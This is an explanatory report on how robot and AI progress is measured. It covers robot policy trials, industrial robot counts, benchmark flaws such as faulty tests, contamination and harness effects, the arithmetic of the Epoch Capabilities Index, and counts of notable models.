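In six categories of task, including stacking and opening and closing things, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts on tasks with a difficulty rating of 1 to 4, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. The general-purpose models did at least as well as the specialised ones overall. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the specialised model in 265, and they tied in 242. Grok 4.7 was the exception, scoring an average of 7.5 points below its opponents.

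Nguyen and colleagues also tested the vision-language-action models after training them on demonstrations of the tasks. Each policy received 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks (five tasks per robot) and then attempted each task 25 times. Operators recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the test conditions closely matched the training conditions.

| Robot | Best policy | Average success over five tasks |
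|---|---|---|
| Bimanual-YAM | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Franka | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| SO-101 | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | None | 0% |

The gap between 13% and 94% suggests that robots still depend heavily on practice at the exact task. But the open test also used different tasks, some of them very hard, which may explain part of the gap.

Rankings varied from robot to robot. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101 but averaged only 42.4% on the Franka. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.24 across the robots. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the agreement was no better than chance, although π0.5 came first or second on three of the four robots. Each robot had its own five tasks, so the variation may be due to the tasks as much as the hardware. Either way, results from one robot and five tasks provide little evidence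 about any other combination.

Small samples limit this test too. Nguyen and colleagues report perfect scores as 100% with a standard error of zero, because the usual formula gives zero when every attempt succeeds. However, the Wilson interval for 25 successes in 25 attempts runs from 87% to 100%. In two cases the operators stopped the trials for safety, once after a single attempt, and counted every remaining attempt as a failure. That rule is reasonable for a ranking, but the resulting 0% reflects their safety judgement rather than a measured success rate.

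The success rate also depends on how strictly attempts are scored. Asked to close a laptop, the policy MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Counting "nearly shut" as a success would have raised its success rate from 28% to 96%.

Other groups have tried to standardise the hardware instead. Nguyen and colleagues describe RoboDojo, a 2026 benchmark that has 18 physical tasks on three two-armed robots and prescribes the workspace and reset procedure. VLA-REPLICA, also from 2026, provides a low-cost SO-101 set-up that other laboratories can rebuild. Standardised set-ups make results easier to compare but cover a narrower range of scenes. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing on their robots for laboratories that have none.

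### Epoch AI's review of robot capabilities

These experiments compare policies with each other. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI in February 2026, instead examines which useful jobs robots can already do. It covers 14 tasks and includes no new trials, drawing on published demonstrations, papers, company claims and interviews with roboticists. For each task, it assesses the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, and *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects and places. It excludes robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots in service.

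They placed each task on a five-level scale. "Early research stage" means robots have demonstrated only parts of the task, and "production deployment" means robots do it commercially with proven economic value. Eight of the ratings show the range.

| Task | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws |
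| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots grill meat and make sandwiches, but none has made pasta or a salad |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug connectors into exposed ports, but none has tried a full PC |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots load dishwashers or wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | One robot worked for an hour at about 95% accuracy |
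| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots fold towels commercially, but not the full range of clothes |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Robots serve paying customers in small zones |
| Pick items of varying fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan works in warehouses at close to human speed |

Robots do best where the surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. An error of ten centimetres doesn't matter for a delivery robot, but it does for a robot reaching for a glass. Rivière and Denain therefore rate navigation well ahead of manipulation.

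They consider speed a lesser obstacle than transfer. Most of the robots are three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work. A slow home robot can fold laundry while the owner is out. Prices range from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes from containers. A low price doesn't help much if the buyer has to retrain the robot to handle new pans.

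The grades depend on how Rivière and Denain worded the tasks. They acknowledge that more demonstrations exist for cooking than for furniture assembly, and that cooking shares the lowest grade because they also required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Without that requirement, cooking might have graded one level higher. The reliability figures at the top of the scale are also less certain than they appear. The estimate of over 99% for warehouse picking comes from interviews. For underwater inspection, Rivière and Denain found no official figures and infer a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use.

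### How to read a demonstration video

Much of the review's evidence comes from companies' promotional videos of their robots. Rivière and Denain give a company credit for what its video shows, but assume that a robot's skills don't transfer to new objects or places unless the video shows this. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, filmed a robot unlocking a door with a key. Because the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, Rivière and Denain conclude that it had probably trained on that lock.

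They also check which parts of the job people did for the robot. In the furniture video, the last plank had purpose-built handles. A cooking robot called Zippy started with ingredients that people had already peeled and cut. A video of 1X's Neo watering plants appears to show a robot under remote control. The speed of the footage also matters. Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case changes speed so often that the robot's pace is hard to judge. Figure's package-sorting video is stronger evidence because it runs for an hour without a cut.

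Even a fair video doesn't show how many attempts failed. Engineers can film until the robot succeeds, so one success on film is compatible with a success rate of 95% or 5%. Physical Intelligence's robots attempted tasks from the "Robot Olympics", a list that an outsider had designed to be difficult. They learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations, and their average success rate was around 52%. The headline of Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* nonetheless describes the robots as having beaten the test within months. The result is still a real advance in capability. The test's author told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers, because he had expected tasks such as using a key to require a sense of touch.

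Nguyen and colleagues' later results mostly support the review's emphasis on transfer. They also include an independent test of a humanoid, the type of robot shown in many of the videos. The review describes a clip from the company MindOn in which a Unitree G1 waters plants, rather sloppily. In the independent test, five policies each had 25 attempts at five tasks on a G1 and never completed one, although they met between 13% and 23% of the intermediate criteria on average. MindOn may well have better software than those five policies, but outsiders can't tell because the company hasn't published its number of attempts.

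### What the count of industrial robots includes

The most widely quoted robot statistics count robots and don't measure their performance. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts industrial robots through its survey of suppliers. IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year*, following Our World in Data, defines these as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machines in industrial settings. The count excludes software and consumer devices, and a robot with a fixed program counts the same as one with a learned policy.

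The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives the installations for 2025.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | More than 600,000 | +11% |

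The operational stock grew by 9%, or roughly 410,000 robots, to 5 million. This means about 190,000 older robots must have left the count during the year.

China accounts for nearly all of the worldwide growth. The IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counts 542,000 robots installed in factories in 2024, and The Robot Report puts China's share at 295,000. That leaves about 247,000 for the rest of the world, which installed about the same number in 2025. Robot-learning research advanced considerably between those years, and laboratories everywhere can download many of the policies. If better policies were driving installations, the numbers should have risen in Japan and Germany too.

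Demand from manufacturers explains the pattern much better. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics factories installed 96,400 robots, car factories 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the Chinese total. Installations in car factories rose by 38% in a year.

Brazil is an even clearer example. Its installations rose by 38% to almost 4,300, an increase of about 1,200. Its car industry alone installed about 1,400 more robots than the year before, so the rest of Brazilian industry must have installed fewer. The IFR's explanation is that Chinese carmakers were probably building up production there. In South Korea, the IFR expects demand to pick up in 2027 because carmakers have already planned investments.

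AI may yet have a larger effect on these numbers. The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, partly because advances in AI and machine vision make robots useful for more jobs and easier to program. But it also cites ageing populations, labour shortages and the relocation of factories, and a yearly total doesn't show how much each one contributes. The IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the US recovery to the food industry and to sectors outside manufacturing. Demand from new kinds of customer could mean that robots have become more adaptable, but these customers could equally be buying ordinary packing machines.

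### Robot density and its denominator

Robot density adds a second source of error because it depends on the count of manufacturing employees. In November 2024, the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* put China third in the world, at 470 robots per 10,000 employees, which implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael divided the same stock of robots by 105 million manufacturing workers and got 167 per 10,000.

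The IFR has since revised China's robot density from 470 to 166, which ranks 22nd. The new figure, in *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas* from April 2026, uses updated data from China's statistics bureau. The fall came entirely from the revised count of workers. China had been adding robots every year and by then had about 2 million in operation, more than any other country.

A revision of that size also affects the world average. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) announced a record of 162. The release of April 2026 gave 132, and the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) announced a "new peak" of 152 in November. Plotted together, the three published numbers show a fall and a partial recovery, although the stock of robots grew throughout. Between the last two numbers, density rose by 15% while the stock rose by 9%, so either the world's factories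 lost about 5% of their workers or the IFR revised the employment data again.

### Operating records

The IFR's separate count of professional service robots is a slightly better indicator of autonomy. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than the year before. The largest group, with 117,000, was for transport and logistics, and many robots in this group have to navigate around people and obstacles on their own. But the shipment figures include robots that do this badly.

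A record of work done is better evidence, provided it includes how often people had to step in. For driverless cars, this means recording the miles driven without a human at the wheel and the number of interventions and crashes over those miles. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a serious crash. If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about three per million miles, because a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of driving a million miles without one. To demonstrate a rate below one per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a serious crash.

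Interventions are more common than crashes, so they provide useful evidence sooner, but they are also easier to redefine. One company may count only the times a safety driver takes the wheel, while another also counts every question the car sends to a remote operator. A company can also lower its rate of interventions per mile by keeping its cars off difficult streets. Comparing two fleets therefore requires the same definition and similar roads. A total of miles driven doesn't show how often interventions occur unless the number of interventions is also reported.

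The same caution applies to other robots in service. Rivière and Denain sometimes treat sustained deployment as a sign of high reliability, but one of their examples suggests that this can be misleading. Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but also that remote operators had to take over in many unusual situations. A customer might be satisfied with that service even though the robot didn't do all of the work.

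The review's most detailed operating record for robots that handle objects comes from DYNA Robotics. In one continuous 24-hour run, its robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. It failed about five times, which gives a Wilson interval of 98.6% to 99.7%, far narrower than is possible with a laboratory test of ten or 25 attempts. The attempts weren't fully independent, since they involved the same robot on the same day. DYNA's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, so up to 2,000 failed. These are the company's own figures, and they cover simple, uniform items. They are strong evidence that a learned policy can do one narrow job all day, but not that it could fold a household's mixed laundry.

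## Benchmark scores of foundation models

Far more benchmark scores are available for language models than for robots, because testing language models requires no physical trials. But a single benchmark rarely stays useful for tracking progress for long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Before that happens, answers can leak into the models' training data, and some tasks often turn out to contain errors. Epoch therefore also combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, which stays useful for longer but relies on more assumptions.

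### FrontierMath and its corrected problems

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, solved 13% of the hardest problems, called Tier 4, in one of Epoch's runs. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI now claims 98% for its latest model in *GPT-6 Astra*. That is 40 of Tier 4's 41 private problems, so a better model could solve only one more.

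Part of the rise came from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of an original 350. Tier 4 had 12 corrections and 7 deletions among its 50 problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so such errors lower scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose after the correction and that rankings stayed broadly the same. A chart that joined the two versions would show a jump in June 2026 even if no model had improved.

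Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had already changed some Tier 4 scores that January. One problem had a faulty grader, and five OpenAI models turned out to have solved it. Another had a faulty question, so Epoch gave the corrected question only to the models that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved it.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which could have helped its models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%) at least once. An unfair advantage would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule one out.

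### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, which it called a relatively low rate.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

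| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | Correct fixes fail because they differ in some detail |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | Tests check for features that the description never mentions |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

In one task with narrow tests, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that used a different function name would fail.

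OpenAI audited the tasks where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks have no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. That limit could explain much of the recent slowdown, in which the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

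Some models have been exposed to the benchmark's tasks or solutions before being tested. Both are public, so developers may collect them along with other training data, a problem known as *contamination*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software in which it was added. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks.

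OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. Its examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a score of 80.9% could be too low or too high.

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a fix is good enough to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The tests check whether the code works, while a maintainer may also care whether it is clear and fits the rest of the project.

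OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An easier way to find such tasks is to look for questions that unusually many models get wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that does this and then has a language model explain what might be wrong with each question. Of the questions it flagged in nine popular benchmarks, 84% had real flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

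### One model, two harnesses

A *harness* is the software that runs a model on a benchmark. It presents the tasks, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to the model. When Epoch upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more dramatic example. In this benchmark, models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and goals. Members of the public can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's scores under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and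 condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

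Several reports compared results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, was 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. But a different harness could also have raised the older model's score. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain from preserving the reasoning and condensing the conversation.

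ARC Prize considers both scores valid. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes it better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Either works for a time series if every point uses the same one. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on this choice, since 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement and 62.7% leaves a lot. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

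### A review of 445 benchmarks

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions, no leaked answers and a consistent harness may not test the ability it is named for. In *Measuring What Matters*, a systematic review of this problem of construct validity (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models, so in most cases readers couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

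The review covers published papers, and many of the benchmarks in them have little influence on how people track progress. A weakness in a paper's methods also doesn't show how inaccurate its scores are. But the finding limits what combining benchmarks can achieve. If familiarity with exam questions raises scores on a hundred tests of "reasoning", it will raise their average too.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

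The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the score to a chess player's Elo rating, which summarises a player's results against many opponents. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded that paper and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

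Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. With every slope set to 1, this is the Rasch model that Nguyen and colleagues used to rank robot policies.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Model X has a capability of 130 and model Y has a capability of 145.

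| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 12% |
| Model Y | 82% | 38% |

In practice, Epoch knows only the scores and has to work backwards from them. Rearranging the formula gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α, where *p* is the score. Model Y's 82% on the old benchmark puts it 15 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 38% on the new one puts it 5 points below, so the new benchmark must be 20 points harder. Suppose model Z comes out later, is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 62%. That puts it at 155, which is 5 points above the new benchmark's difficulty and 25 points above model X. Models X and Z can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark because model Y was tested on both.

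If model Y were unusually good at the new benchmark's type of task, that benchmark would look too easy and model Z would get too low a score. Averaging out such quirks requires many overlapping models. The index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes a model about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI saturates much sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for designers. A benchmark with questions of similar difficulty separates similar models well, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty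 more widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

The formula also shows why scores near the maximum carry little information. On ARC-AGI, one extra ECI point raises a score of 50% by about 5 percentage points but a score of 98% by only 0.4 points. A single ambiguous question could easily obscure a difference that small.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

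Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, because benchmark scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would keep the differences between them the same, and therefore all the predicted scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predicted scores unchanged.

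GPT-5's score of 150 therefore doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30 and GPT-5 to 50, the same data would have put GPT-5 67% ahead. Comparisons between differences don't have this problem. If the index rises by 6 points in one year and 14 in another, the second rise is 2.3 times as large whatever values Epoch chooses for the two anchors.

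That ratio still depends on the shape of the curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the distances on the scale, as they do for IQ. A different curve could fit the same scores about equally well while stretching the upper end of the scale and squeezing the lower end. The models would stay in the same order, but an apparent acceleration might shrink or grow. Gradual stretching couldn't create a sudden bend in the trend, so a sharp change is better evidence than a slow one.

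When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. If this relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

### The index since 2023

Each model in this table set a record for the index when it came out, except GPT-4, which starts the series. All values come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

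| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

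Epoch fits one straight line to the leading *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the leading models without that ability. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Their line started nearly 5 points above the other and has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other models.

How much the index has accelerated depends heavily on GPT-4. It was so far ahead of other models that it led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, as Epoch AI notes. The next record, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only 0.3 points higher. Epoch's slower trend line starts with GPT-4, so it includes that flat year. In the following year, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. The index has clearly grown faster since early 2024 than it did in 2023, but it is less clear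 how much of the acceleration came from reasoning models.

The data contain no new record between Claude Fable 5's in June 2026 and mid-August, though Claude Opus 5 came close in July with 161.6. The trend line had reached 164.5 by 13 August, but its 90% interval for the next record ran from 161.2 to 169.9. Earlier records had also lasted more than three months, so two months without a new one is no sign of a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra came out just after the data ended.

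### Objections to a single index

The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch says it looks for diverse, widely used and economically valuable tests that aren't yet saturated, and it excludes tests that aren't scored between 0 and 1. To show how much the choice of tests matters, it also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than on the other tests. But Epoch scales the separate scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce the cybersecurity score.

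*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post, replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. By its estimates, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge but still trail human experts on fluid intelligence, a difference that a single score hides. However, four of the analysis's ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, so the estimates of when models overtake them shifted by months or even years.

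Faults in individual benchmarks can also affect the index. A harness that lowers every model's score equally only makes the benchmark look harder, but contamination that grows over time can be mistaken for growing capability. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so their models may be further behind than the index suggests. Developers can also choose which scores to publish, but Epoch reduces the effect of this by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

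Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's past ECI may change even if nobody has tested it again. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is fixed at 20 points. If new data suggested that this gap was 10% larger than previously thought, every other gap would shrink by about 9%, and so would the yearly growth. Values from different editions therefore shouldn't go in the same chart. The growth rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from one edition and would shrink by the same percentage, so their ratio wouldn't change.

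Physical tasks are the largest gap in coverage. Epoch describes the ECI as a measure of language-model capability, and a high score gives little indication of how well a model can control a robot. GPT-6 Astra, one of the three general-purpose models in Nguyen and colleagues' robot tests, rarely succeeded. Adding robot benchmarks to the index would be difficult because most robot policies can't attempt a mathematics problem, so few systems have scores on both kinds of test. General-purpose models that can also control robots could now link the two, but three models on one robot benchmark would be very little data.

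## Counts of notable and foundation models

A count of AI models gives each qualifying model equal weight, regardless of quality, so the total depends heavily on the rule for qualifying. The best-known count, published in Stanford HAI's AI Index using Epoch AI's database, lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China for 2025. Totals under other rules range from a few dozen models with very large training runs to more than a million uploads to the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025.

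### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if it meets three conditions. Reliable documents must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must learn rather than follow fixed rules, and someone must have trained it. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the earliest learning machines, although the machine has no paper of its own. Epoch AI leaves out a historically important work of theory on such machines because nobody trained a model for it.

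Epoch AI says that an automated search looks for new models every week and that staff add others by hand. The amount of effort has varied over the years. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, mentions a plan to add 1,000 systems and offers to pay outsiders who find missing ones. An effort like that raises the totals for past years.

A model in the database counts as notable if it meets any one of six criteria.

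| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Citations | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Use | Over one million monthly active users |
| State of the art | Good reason to believe it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest |
| Historical significance | As significant as the criteria above |
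| Staff discretion | At least as notable as the criteria above |

A model usually qualifies as "state of the art" by setting a record on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff also accept other convincing evidence. For example, they included the weather model GraphCast because it beat other models on a weather database that isn't a standalone benchmark.

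In Epoch AI's list of data fields, 1,128 of 3,731 models (30%) meet at least one criterion. The list is undated, but the database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, so the figure is probably from later that year. Epoch has a citation count for 40% of the models and a training cost for only 6%, so staff can't apply the cost criterion precisely to most of them.

### How the criteria changed

The citation threshold used to be 1,000, and the cost criterion is fairly new. Epoch's documents from the past few years differ on both.

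| Document | Citations | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Database guide, last edited February 2024 | Over 1,000 | No criterion |
| Database page, September 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |
| Documentation, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model if that is more |
| Database page, about mid-2026 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |

Epoch AI's staff evidently raised the threshold and forgot to update the database page. The *Changelog* has three entries, dated from June 2024 to July 2025, and none mentions either change. Two researchers who download the same file can therefore cite different definitions for it, both from Epoch.

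The effect on yearly totals depends on whether Epoch applied the new threshold to models already in the database. If it did, models with 3,000 citations that meet no other notability criterion have been removed from the counts for every year. If it didn't, such a model from 2021 still counts but one from 2025 does not, so the totals for recent years are lower than they would have been under the old rule.

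The cost criterion becomes stricter every year because it is tied to the cost of the most expensive model. One per cent of that cost exceeds $1 million once the model costs more than $100 million, and Epoch AI says the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the most expensive model cost $300 million, a new model would need to cost $3 million to qualify. Epoch also estimates that spending on training large models grows 2.4-fold a year, and the threshold would rise at the same rate.

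Llama 2-70B, Meta's 2023 language model, shows an ambiguity in this rule. Epoch estimates that it cost about $1.1 million to train and lists cost as one reason it is notable. That amount is less than 1% of what the leading models cost today, so Epoch either compares each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release or hasn't rechecked the older entries.

### One author is enough for a country

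Stanford HAI counts a model toward a country's total if at least one author is at an institution there, the same rule it uses for papers. A model by ten researchers in Beijing and one in Seattle therefore adds one each to the Chinese and US totals, but only one to the world total.

The seven countries and regions in Stanford's chart for 2025 have a total of 89 notable models, compared with 95 worldwide. The difference doesn't show how many models Stanford counted twice, because the chart leaves out other countries.

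Many models also have no listed authors. Epoch AI has a country for 98% of its records but authors for only 73%, so for about a quarter of them the country must come from the organisation. This affects companies that do research in several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom has only one notable model for 2025, so at least 11 of Google's 12 were not counted as British. By contrast, Epoch AI credits the United Kingdom with 41 "large-scale" models (those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP) over all years to September 2025, nearly as many as the European Union's 45. The British total probably depends a good deal on how Google DeepMind's models are assigned in each count.

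### Fifty American models or fifty-nine

Stanford published two different counts of notable models for 2025. The 2026 AI Index chapter on model releases gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, based on a copy of Epoch's data taken on 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35, with no explanation of the difference.

The most likely reason is that somebody updated the web page from a later copy of the database. Both totals rose by similar proportions, 18% for the United States and 17% for China, as expected if Epoch had kept finding 2025 models after February. An unrelated difference also suggests that it is the corrected version. The web page compares the water used to run GPT-4o with the drinking needs of 1.2 million people, while the chapter has 12 million, and the chapter's own chart supports the smaller number.

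The ratio of American to Chinese models is nearly the same in the chapter (1.67) and on the web page (1.69), but the totals differ. A writer who takes 50 from one edition and 59 from another could report an 18% rise that comes entirely from changes in Epoch's records.

### The fall since 2023

In Stanford HAI's chart of models by type of access, the worldwide totals are 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Stanford says releases declined in every major region in 2025.

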